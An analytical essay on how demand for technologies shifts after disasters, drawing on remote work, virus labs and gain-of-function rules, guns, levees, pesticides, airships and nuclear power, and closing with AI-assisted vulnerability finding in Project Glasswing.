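Before the pandemic, Americans worked fewer than 5% of their paid days at home, according to HCAMag's *New study shows work from home is settling down*. The investment research firm Zacks puts the peak at 61.6%, in about May 2020. The rate was about 26% by July 2026, according to the monthly survey of American workers that Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*. They calculate that the pandemic's permanent effect on remote work equals almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace.

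The peak partly reflects how the survey measured working from home. In the first months, the survey asked people whether they were working at home, working on business premises or not working, and the rate excluded those who were not working. Suppose that of 100 workers, 45 start working from home, 30 stay at their workplaces and 25 lose their jobs. The rate is then 60%, although only 45 of the original 100 are working from home.

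Remote work has also kept declining slightly. People with graduate degrees worked 59% of their days at home in 2020, 36% in 2023 and about 33% in the first part of 2026. For people with no education beyond high school, the share fell from 31% to 20% and then 19%. Among full-time employees, 62% now work entirely on site, 26% split their week between home and workplace, and 12% are fully remote. Employees who have worked remotely would like about half a day more at home each week than they get, so employers' preferences are one of the limits on remote work.

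### Online shopping

Online shopping returned much closer to its earlier path. Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues (2022), in *Back to Trend*, used Mastercard records to track the online share of card spending in 47 economies. In each economy's worst month for infections, usually in early 2022, the share was on average 57% higher than in 2019. In April 2023 it was still 16% higher, but only one percentage point above the level projected from its growth in 2018 and 2019.

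Restaurants and bars had the sharpest rise and fall. Their online share rose from 7.3% in 2019 to 32.6% at the peak, but by April 2023 it had fallen below its earlier trend. Chemists, clothing shops and sellers of electrical appliances kept more of their gains.

The surge could easily have looked like a lasting change if it had been studied too early. *E-Commerce During COVID* (Cavallo, January 2022), an earlier version of the same research, reported a longer-lasting shift in retail and restaurants, but the effect for restaurants disappeared with another year of data.

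The conclusion also depends on what would have happened without the pandemic. Alcedo and colleagues drew their trend from only two years of data. They also cite official American figures showing that the online share of retail sales rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2019. If the share had kept growing by half a percentage point a year, it would have reached about 14.5% in 2026, or about 17.4% if it had kept growing at the same percentage rate. The actual share was 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). The pandemic therefore left either a modest permanent increase or none, depending on which trend one extends.

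| Measure | Before the pandemic | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American paid workdays at home | Under 5% | 61.6% (about May 2020) | About 26% (July 2026) |
| Online share of card spending, average of 47 economies (2019 = 100) | 100 | 157 | 116 (April 2023) |
| Online share of American retail sales | 11% (2019) | Still rising | 17.1% (second quarter of 2026) |

### Computers at work

In *How Pandemic Accelerated Digital Transformation in Advanced Economies*, Jaumotte, Oikonomou and colleagues (2023) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used a broader measure, the share of workers who use a computer connected to the internet. In Sweden, more than four-fifths of workers already did so before the pandemic. Countries that had lagged behind adopted the technology faster during the pandemic, though gaps remained.

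*Digitalization During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Jaumotte, Li and colleagues, 2023), the full study, describes this as a partial catch-up by the less digitalised parts of advanced economies. It also found that higher digitalisation had protected productivity and employment. A manager whose competitors had kept working through the lockdowns therefore had a reason to buy similar systems even after the danger passed. But the figures do not show how much of the growth came from that motive and how much would have happened anyway.

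### Why remote work lasted

*Demand-Driven Technical Change* (Davis, Bloom and Codreanu, 2026) discusses several reasons why remote work outlived the lockdowns. Companies had already paid for equipment and training, and going back to the office would not recover the money. Working at home had also gone better than workers and employers expected, and it lost much of its stigma. An employee who asked to work from home in 2018 might have looked lazy, but after 2020 nearly every office worker had done it.

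Learning increased online shopping much less than it increased remote work. Alcedo and colleagues measured the share of active businesses that had ever sold online and the share of active customers who had ever bought online. Both kept rising after the surge, while the online share of spending fell. Most people who went back to the shops evidently knew how to buy online and preferred not to. The pandemic removed an obstacle to remote work by dispelling the belief that it would go badly, but inexperience had not been the obstacle to online shopping.

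Emergency policies could make a change temporary or help it last. Online spending rose most where governments both restricted movement and gave households money, and it fell as those policies ended. Support for medical appointments by video lasted longer. In 2020 the American government let Medicare, its health insurance for older people, pay for many more of these appointments, and Congress later extended the permission several times.

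New inventions also improved the technology. Davis and colleagues searched 5.6 million American patent applications for 49 terms such as "video conference" and "remote work". The share of applications containing at least one of these terms rose from 0.42% in 2019 to 0.72% in 2023, and in mid-2025 it was still about 50% above its pre-pandemic level. Corporations accounted for the increase, while universities showed no clear change, which suggests that companies were responding to a larger market.

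The first version of this research, *COVID-19 Shifted Patent Applications toward Technologies* (Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova, 2021), found that the share more than doubled between January and September 2020. Companies might only have been hurrying to patent nearly finished inventions. If so, the share should have fallen back within two or three years, but it did not.

The increase looks smaller against a longer baseline. The share averaged about 0.5% from 2010 to 2019 and about 0.7% after March 2020, a rise of roughly 40%. Some inventors may also have started mentioning remote work because it had become fashionable. But the largest gains were in fields such as video calls and speech recognition, where remote workers would benefit most.

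Better tools make remote work more attractive, and more remote workers make it more profitable to improve the tools. In the feedback model, these improvements raise X0, the amount of the technology people would use with no further crisis. Defensive demand for AI after a disaster could also raise X0 if it led companies to develop better models, because customers would keep using those models for ordinary work.

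### Laboratories under suspicion

People still dispute whether the virus that causes COVID-19 passed to humans from wild or farmed animals or came from a laboratory, perhaps after researchers had altered it. The political argument about the pandemic also continues. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Anthony Fauci, who had led the American government's infectious disease institute, declined to answer dozens of questions about the government's response, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

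Governments kept building laboratories for dangerous viruses despite suspicion of them. The most secure operate at Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4). King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) reports that the number of BSL-4 laboratories in operation, under construction or planned rose from 59 in 23 countries in 2021 to 69 in 27 countries in 2023. The figures come from Global BioLabs, a project the college runs with George Mason University.

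Most of the new construction was in Asia, and Global BioLabs (2023) notes that India alone had announced four BSL-4 laboratories. More than 60% of BSL-4 laboratories were government-run public health institutions, intended mainly to protect people from disease. This demand was defensive, but an accident at a laboratory that helps a country prepare for a pandemic could also start one. About three-quarters of the laboratories already operating were in cities, where an escaped virus could infect many people. Filippa Lentzos, one of the project's leaders, warned that many of the Asian countries building new laboratories scored poorly on managing the risks.

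It is harder to show that the pandemic caused the growth. Business Standard's *Covid-19 lab leak fight obscures the global rise of high-security biolabs* compares the 69 laboratories in 2023 with 25 about a decade earlier. But the 69 included 18 that had not yet opened. If the earlier figure covered only working laboratories, the equivalent for 2023 was 51, so the number had roughly doubled rather than nearly tripled. These laboratories also take years to plan and build, so governments must have begun most of the 59 counted in 2021 before COVID-19. The ten added by 2023 are better evidence of a response to the pandemic, though some of those may also have come from older plans.

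The anthrax attacks of 2001, when someone posted deadly spores to American politicians and journalists, had already given governments a reason to build BSL-4 laboratories. Dark Daily's *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven as having* dates the growth in these laboratories to around that time. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory that studied defences against biological weapons, but the suspect died before any trial. If the FBI was right, governments expanded this kind of research after a scientist in the field carried out an attack.

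The increase in BSL-4 laboratories is only indirect evidence about research, and does not establish that governments spent more on virology after the pandemic or that dangerous experiments became more common. A BSL-4 laboratory may diagnose patients and never alter a virus, and researchers can do some risky experiments in less secure buildings.

### American limits on risky virus research

Scientists use gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. The United States had rules for some of this work before COVID-19, including policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. In 2024 the government issued a stricter policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

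The day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the order called for an immediate end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write new rules. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, told Reason (2025) that there had been no practical reason for the delay.

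The new rules appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating one that has died out. An independent body must review any project that might produce such an outcome before the government can fund it. Researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose their federal funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years.

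The ban has important gaps. It covers federal money, and the government would need a new law to stop all privately funded work. It also allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. A scientist could therefore use a federal grant to design a more transmissible virus with AI, but not to make it. The White House has promised to set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are developing together.

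The policy also allows for defensive demand by permitting the development of essential vaccines and treatments. During a declared emergency, officials can ask for research needed for the response to be reviewed within 30 days, if its likely benefits exceed its risks. The next pandemic could therefore speed up approval of some research on dangerous pathogens.

Scientists disagree about whether the limits are in the right place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

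The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that the restrictions would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe. This is an argument for repair demand. ASM may be right that this would save lives, but it speaks for people whose work the ban affects and who have a professional interest in continuing the research.

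Federal agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. The suspensions that began in 2025 continue until the agencies have issued it and set up the new reviews. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the agency's biosafety rules, which cover genetic material that scientists have altered or made, to all biohazards.

### Growth before restriction

Soares wrote in 2022 that campaigners against gain-of-function research had achieved "approximately nothing". That is now out of date, but the executive order cut off federal money more than five years after the pandemic began, and the government still had not settled where the virus came from. Governments can evidently restrict a technology blamed for a disaster while the facts are in dispute, though perhaps too late to prevent a second disaster.

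The new laboratories were built mainly in Asia, while the ban applies to certain experiments funded by the American government. Another country could therefore build a laboratory for work that the United States refuses to fund. The pandemic does not fully explain either change, because both the construction and the rules had begun years earlier.

Even so, virology is a better guide than remote work to what might follow an AI disaster, because governments that built virus laboratories had to weigh their protective value against the possibility that a laboratory had caused the pandemic. Remote work is more useful for judging how long a surge in AI use would last. If hospitals installed AI because of a disaster and found that it worked better than expected, they might keep it, as employers kept remote work. If they already knew what it could do and used it only because an emergency left them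 no choice, many might give it up afterward, as diners went back to restaurants when they reopened.

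## Guns, levees and pesticides, and technologies that were given up

Guns, levees and pesticides show how people treat a technology that has certainly harmed or failed them. Virology cannot show this, because nobody has proved that a laboratory caused the pandemic. In all three cases people responded to trouble by getting more of the technology, and researchers have measured some of the results. By contrast, disasters helped to end the use of passenger airships and German nuclear power.

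### Gun sales after Sandy Hook

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The Wellesley College economists Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight estimate that Americans bought about 3 million more guns than usual over the next four months (summarised in Wellesley 2017). The United States has no national register of gun sales, so they inferred sales from the background checks that licensed dealers request on customers.

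Accidental gun deaths rose at the same time, by 27% overall and 64% among children, and the rise was larger in states where sales had risen more. Wellesley puts the additional deaths at 60, more than twice the number killed at the school, and 20 of the 60 were children. *The impact of spikes in handgun acquisitions on firearm-related harms* (Laqueur, Kagawa and colleagues, 2019) cites the same study but gives 137, so the exact toll is unclear. Levine said the deaths would not have risen if owners had always stored their guns properly. Safer storage would cut the harm per gun without reducing sales.

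Laqueur and colleagues had better sales data, because California records nearly every legal handgun sale. They studied the 11 weeks that began with President Obama's re-election in November 2012 and included the Sandy Hook shooting. Californians bought about 36,000 more handguns than earlier sales predicted, an increase of more than 55%. Cities with bigger surges had more gun injuries over the following year. Statewide, the researchers linked the surge to about 290 additional injuries, a rise of nearly 4%, though the true number could be anywhere from zero to 616. Bicycle, machinery and road injuries showed no such pattern, which suggests these cities had not become more dangerous in general.

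### Fear of a ban or a wish for protection

People who buy guns after a mass shooting may want protection, or they may want to buy before an expected ban. Elections help separate these motives because they can make new laws seem likely without a shooting. *A Time-Series Analysis of Firearm Purchasing After Mass Shooting Events* (Liu and Wiebe, 2019) compared monthly background checks with a forecast based on past months. Checks exceeded the forecast by about 326,000 when Obama won in 2008, by 244,000 when he won again in 2012, and by 555,000 after the Sandy Hook shooting.

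But checks also exceeded the forecast by about 92,000 after the September 11 attacks. The hijackers used no guns, and people had little reason to expect a gun ban in response, so the extra buyers probably wanted protection.

Porfiri, Barak-Ventura and Ruiz Marín (2020), in *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations*, compared the two motives using monthly data from 1999 to 2017, a period with 87 mass shootings. They counted newspaper articles about gun control and about shootings, and calculated how much each count helped to predict the next month's background checks. Their measure, transfer entropy, is a difference between two uncertainties:

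Transfer entropy = uncertainty about next month's checks given this month's checks − uncertainty given this month's checks and this month's news coverage

Suppose background checks are equally likely to be high or low next month, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If knowing the news coverage raised the chance of a correct forecast to 90%, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.47 bits, and the transfer entropy would be the difference, about 0.53 bits. If the coverage didn't improve the forecast, the transfer entropy would be zero.

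Media coverage of gun control helped predict gun purchases in states with strict gun laws and in states with permissive ones. Neither the shootings nor coverage of them was a statistically significant predictor. Porfiri and colleagues conclude that fear of new laws is the stronger motive, but they do not rule out self-protection. Because the figures are monthly, the analysis could also miss the link when someone hears about a shooting and buys a gun the same week.

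Daily figures partly fill this gap. Slote, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *How advocacy groups on Twitter and media coverage can drive US firearm acquisition*, examined 2,923 days between 2012 and 2020. More coverage of gun laws led to more background checks the next day, and this held in all 30 versions of the analysis. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.084 after allowing for the other factors. Coverage of mass shootings had no direct effect, but it led to more coverage of gun laws a day later, so shootings may affect sales indirectly.

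Slote and colleagues also think that coverage of violent crime leads people to buy guns for protection within about a week, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They found an increase in background checks after six days and a decrease after seven, and each result appeared in fewer than half of the versions of the analysis.

Comparing gun purchases near a shooting with those farther away gives better evidence that buyers want protection. After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, gun purchases in the area rose by 85%, compared with 50% after Sandy Hook, according to research cited by Porfiri and colleagues. Laqueur and colleagues report that handgun purchases across California rose by 41% after San Bernardino and 53% after Sandy Hook. All Californians could hear the same talk of new laws, so the larger response near the attack suggests that people there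 feared for their safety.

The people who buy guns after a mass shooting may be a small group. Stroebe, Leander and Kruglanski surveyed American men just before and just after the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting (*The impact of the Orlando mass shooting on fear of victimization*, 2017). Neither gun owners nor other men planned to spend more on guns after the attack, although background checks surged that month. Stroebe and colleagues infer that the buyers are "an atypical minority". A crisis can therefore raise total sales without changing most people's plans.

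Gun sales do not usually rise after a mass shooting either. At least one type of background check increased after 26 of the 124 shootings that Liu and Wiebe studied, decreased after 22 and showed no clear change after the other 76. Handgun checks were more likely to increase after shootings that received heavy news coverage.

The surges are also short. Californian handgun sales returned to normal about six weeks after Sandy Hook, and national background checks fell below the forecast in February, June and July 2013, probably in part because some buyers had brought their purchases forward. Liu and Wiebe suggest the declines may also be a return to normal after an extreme month. But guns last for decades, so any sales that would not otherwise have happened left more guns in homes long after the surge ended.

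### Building behind levees

When a river breaks through a levee, the owners of the land behind it usually want a stronger one, which is repair demand. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White describes this happening along the lower Mississippi. Planters built private levees there in the 1850s, and a series of floods beginning in 1859 broke through many of them. The federal government gradually took over the levee work. After the 1916 flood broke through more weak levees, Congress authorised up to $45 million to strengthen the system.

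In 1927 the Mississippi flooded 27,000 square miles. The government, which had relied mainly on levees for decades, again built more of them, but it also added dams, spillways and floodways (areas set aside to take excess water).

Levees can also create a need for other levees. In the valleys of the Illinois and Yazoo rivers, neighbouring districts each had good reason to wall off their own land, and they competed to do so. This left the rivers less room, and floods rose several feet higher than engineers had expected. The higher water made other levees less effective and flooded unprotected land more deeply.

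A levee may also encourage people to build on the land behind it. When a flood overtops the levee, it destroys more property, and the greater value of that property seems to justify a higher levee. Researchers call this the levee effect and usually credit Gilbert White with the idea. According to a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet, White's work demonstrated that flood defences can increase the damage when people develop land they wrongly believe is safe.

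White's own book is more cautious. White argues that flood losses are "largely acts of man", because people have moved onto land that rivers naturally flood, but also says that levees apparently cause no major changes in how people use urban land. White notes, though, that flood protection could encourage a city centre to expand on a flood plain, as happened in Ohio's Miami Valley after a flood in 1913.

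Later studies support the stronger version. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees increased the rate of home building by more than 50% compared with areas that had none. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined data on thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use records. It found that after a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more on the land behind it than in the surrounding county. Growth slowed in some counties, however, and the researchers think regulation may have gradually reversed the effect.

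More building behind a levee makes the next big flood costlier, but the levee may still reduce expected losses. Suppose a river has a 10% chance each year of flooding 100 houses and doing $100,000 of damage to each. The expected loss is $1 million a year. A levee cuts the chance to 1%, and the number of houses then grows to 300. The expected loss falls to $300,000 a year, although a flood that overtops the levee will cost $30 million instead of $10 million. The expected loss would exceed the original $1 million only with more than 1,000 houses.

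Levees have prevented a great deal of damage. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that levees in one Mississippi district prevented $51 million of damage a year, though they increased the risk for a third of the homes behind them. *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) found that levees reduced losses in metropolitan areas more than any other measure, by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder. Flood warnings and advice to householders also helped. So people who demand levees after a flood are often right that levees will protect them.

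Spending on flood protection after a disaster may overlook a better use of the money. A flood in the Ohio Valley in 1937 killed at least 140 people, though a flood on that scale would probably occur less than once a century. The disaster had drawn attention to flooding, and the army's engineers had a plan ready. Their chief recommended $436 million of flood works, mainly to save lives and prevent suffering. White calculated that the government could save some 4,800 lives a year by spending about $3 million annually on treating pneumonia, roughly the cost of maintaining the completed reservoirs.

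### The pesticide treadmill in Peru

Around 1949 cotton growers in Peru's Cañete Valley turned to DDT and other new synthetic insecticides. Yields rose from about 490 kilograms of cotton fibre per hectare in 1950 to about 730 in 1954. As the insecticides became less effective, growers sprayed more often. By 1956 the yield had fallen to about 330 kilograms.

The main reason was that resistant insects survived the spraying and bred. Suppose a field contains a million insects, of which 1,000 are resistant, and each spraying kills 99% of the others. The first spraying kills nearly 99% of the insects, but about one survivor in eleven is resistant. If the survivors breed back to a million before each new spraying, the second kills 90% and the third only 9%, because by then most of the insects are resistant.

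The chemicals also killed predators that had kept the pests in check. *Integrated Pest Management in Peru*, by Palacios Lazo, Lizárraga Travaglini and colleagues, describes the loss of these natural enemies and the collapse of cotton production in 1955–56. Growers with infested fields had a short-term reason to spray, even though spraying had helped cause the infestation. In the feedback model, k rose with each round because past use had increased the amount growers needed.

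Growers elsewhere were also slow to recognise such problems. According to a global history of farming methods published by Weltagrarbericht, early success, heavy advertising and government support led farmers to adopt chemical pest control uncritically. Researchers concentrated on chemicals too, so fewer people worked on alternatives.

After the collapse, the valley's farmers, organised by their association, largely gave up the synthetic insecticides, brought back insects that ate the pests, and coordinated their planting times so that the pests would have nothing to eat for part of the year. Yields recovered within a few years. This approach, which combines several methods and uses chemicals only as a last resort, is now called integrated pest management.

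A single grower could not have done this, because pests and drifting insecticide would have kept arriving from neighbouring fields. The association let all the growers change together. But Herrera (2010), in *First worldwide experience of Integrated Pest Management*, says that an agrarian reform that began in the valley in 1972 reversed these achievements.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The test ended America's nuclear monopoly and led the US government to consider a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, even though the test was not a disaster in the usual sense.

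The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, reported on the hydrogen bomb on 30 October. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* says that the committee unanimously recommended against developing it and that three of the five commissioners agreed. The scientists hoped that "by one means or another" the world could avoid such weapons. But they did not oppose a larger supply of atomic bombs, and said they were not satisfied with the current scale of production of the material for them.

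President Truman also faced pressure to pursue the hydrogen bomb. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, some scientists feared that the Soviet Union was already working on one, and Senator Brien McMahon pressed for a crash programme. Truman complained that the military was trying to "blitz" him into it, though he seems to have had little doubt about his decision. His advisers told him that the Soviets could eventually build the weapon. On 31 January 1950, Truman wrote to David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, ordering work to determine whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. He announced the decision publicly the same day.

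The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less advanced design in 1953 and a comparable one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, Truman's fear of the Soviet Union was justified, and cancelling the American programme would not have stopped the Soviet one. But the American government went ahead without first testing whether an agreement was possible.

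### Airships after the *Hindenburg*

On 6 May 1937 the German passenger airship *Hindenburg* caught fire as it arrived at Lakehurst, New Jersey. The fire killed 36 people, and cinema audiences around the world saw it on film. No airship carried paying passengers across the Atlantic again.

Airships already had a poor record. In 1930 the British airship R101 crashed in France, killing 48 people, and Britain abandoned its programme. The US Navy lost the *Akron* in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the *Macon* two years later.

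Repair demand existed after the *Hindenburg* fire, but politics kept the airship's makers from getting the helium they needed. The *Hindenburg* had used hydrogen, which burns, and they wanted its successor to use helium, which does not. The United States controlled nearly all of the world's helium. Congress agreed to allow exports after the fire, but the government refused to supply Germany after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. The next German airship flew with hydrogen and never carried paying passengers.

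Travellers also had other ways to cross the ocean. Liners were slower but widely available, and in 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers by flying boat, which took about a day, compared with two or three by airship. Passenger airships would probably have disappeared even without the fire, though perhaps later.

The US Navy kept buying airships. During the Second World War it used more than a hundred small ones to watch for enemy submarines and protect convoys. The navy needed this work done, and it had its own supply of helium, which made the airships safer than hydrogen would have.

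### German nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. In June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, delayed briefly by the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

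Germany's decision to give up nuclear power after Fukushima had a long history. Germans had protested against nuclear plants since the 1970s, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had spread radioactive fallout over parts of the country. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear energy, and a law followed in 2002. Merkel's government kept the principle of a phase-out but in late 2010 extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After Fukushima it returned to roughly the earlier timetable.

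Politicians therefore had a plan that many voters already supported, and Merkel's party had an immediate reason to adopt it because a state election was due in Baden-Württemberg that month. The party lost power there after nearly six decades, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the response to an AI disaster would depend on who had prepared a plan. Germany's response to Fukushima fits this argument well.

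Other countries responded differently to the Fukushima accident. France, which got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors. Japan shut down all its reactors but began restarting them in 2015. Germany got less than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power and could replace it with coal, gas and a growing supply of renewable energy, although burning coal causes deaths and warms the climate.

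### Conditions that go with rising demand

The table compares these cases with the earlier cases of cyberattacks and COVID-19. It splits the Cañete case in two because the growers first sprayed more and then changed their methods.

| Case | Demand afterwards | Did it protect the buyer? | Was there a substitute? | Who bore the harm? | Did a rival have it? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
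| Guns after some mass shootings | Short surge in purchases | Many buyers expected it to | Locks and alarms, for some | Buyers' households and others | Criminals did | Individual buyers |
| Levees after floods | More and higher levees | Usually, until water overtopped them | Partly: floodways, warnings, building elsewhere | People behind levees and along the river | Neighbouring districts did | Landowners, later Congress |
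| Insecticides in Cañete before the collapse | More spraying | At first | None that growers trusted | Growers | No | Individual growers |
| Insecticides in Cañete after the collapse | Far less spraying | No longer | Yes | Growers | No | Growers' association |
| Hydrogen bomb after the Soviet test | Government funding for a more powerful weapon | Possibly, by deterrence | More atomic bombs | Everyone, in a war | The Soviet Union had atomic bombs | The president |
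| Security software after cyberattacks | Higher budgets at many victims | Partly | Few | Companies and their customers | Hackers used software too | Companies and agencies |
| Remote work after COVID-19 | Large, lasting rise in use | Yes | Few during lockdowns | It did not cause the crisis | Competing employers did | Governments, then employers and workers |
| Virus laboratories after COVID-19 | More laboratories, but later American limits on research | Possibly | Few for some work | The public, if a laboratory was to blame | Other countries did | Governments |
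| Passenger airships after 1937 | Ended | No | Liners, then aeroplanes | Passengers and crew | No military rival was using them | Operators and the American government |
| German nuclear power after 2011 | Ended by law | Not from any attacker | Coal, gas and renewables | People in Japan | Not as a threat | Parliament |

Demand rose when buyers thought the technology would protect them and saw no equally good substitute. It fell when the technology had stopped offering protection, or never had, and people could meet the same need in another way. The Cañete growers are the best evidence for this, because the crop and the valley stayed the same while both conditions changed. Airships are a similar case, since travellers could do without them while the navy still had a use for them.

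Pressure from a rival can increase demand for a technology, as it did for Truman, but demand can also rise without a rival. Who bears the harm matters less. The Cañete growers damaged their own crops with pesticides for years before they stopped, while Germany closed its reactors after an accident that had hurt nobody in Germany. People can organise to stop a harmful loop, as the growers did through their farmers' association, but Truman's decision alone was enough to start the hydrogen bomb programme.

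If this pattern holds, an attack by criminals using AI would probably raise demand for AI as a defense. A fatal fault in an AI product that customers could easily replace would be more like the case of the airship.

The table's ten rows are not a random sample. Guns, levees and pesticides are included because they are well-known examples of rising demand, and airships and German nuclear power because people gave them up. A fair sample would include many disasters that barely changed demand, like most of the mass shootings that Liu and Wiebe studied. Ten rows are also too few to separate the conditions, because five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers. Even a perfect pattern across the table could be a coincidence.

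Some of the answers also depend on hindsight. Coal and renewables look like a ready substitute for German nuclear power because Germany went on to use them. If it had kept its reactors, as France did, the same table might have listed no good alternative.

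## Whether defence against AI needs more capable AI

In the historical cases, demand usually rose when buyers expected the implicated technology to protect them and saw no good substitute. Whether a substitute existed after an AI catastrophe would depend on the attack. Ordinary software updates would stop some attacks, but stopping others might require a model that nobody has built yet. Misuse is easier to study than rogue AI because criminals and companies already use AI for attack and defence.

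### What Project Glasswing found

Since April 2026, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing have used its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that Mythos soon found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video program FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The programs' maintainers have since fixed both flaws.

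By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. This suggests that defenders can gain a lot from a more capable model, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described security products that run the model in the background. Customers receive a suggested fix or an alert but cannot give the model their own instructions, so a criminal who bought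 such a product could not simply ask it to write an attack.

The three access tiers that Anthropic introduced in October combined Glasswing with another of its programmes.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software |
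| Red Team | Organisations only | Also, authorised attacks on a system to test it |
| Specialized | A small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls, including existing Glasswing members | The fewest restrictions, after vetting by Anthropic and the US government |

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic had found another 5,500 by October in its own scans of open-source software. The partners' total comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

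### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic concluded in May that the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to confirming that they are real, reporting them, writing fixes and getting users to install them. By then it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, since the software industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

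Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found that few of the expected fixes had appeared in Anthropic's public records by November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Those records cover Anthropic's open-source work and leave out the flaws that partners found in their own code.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
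|---|---|
| Found by the models | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,083 |
| Fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of everything the models found and about 4% of what Anthropic had reported. The 4% is the fairer measure, because maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about. Even 4% may be too low. In an earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes when its register listed only 202. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the security expert Bruce Schneier also found the data puzzling and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic had released too few details for others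 to check.

False alarms add to the maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing and examined 34 of them. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity.

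Suppose AI finds 1,000 real software flaws a month, people can check 300, and maintainers can fix 100. A model that finds twice as many flaws would lengthen the queue, but maintainers would still fix only 100 a month. A model that reliably checked its own findings and wrote fixes that maintainers could accept after a quick look would help much more. More capable AI helps defenders mainly when it speeds up the slowest step.

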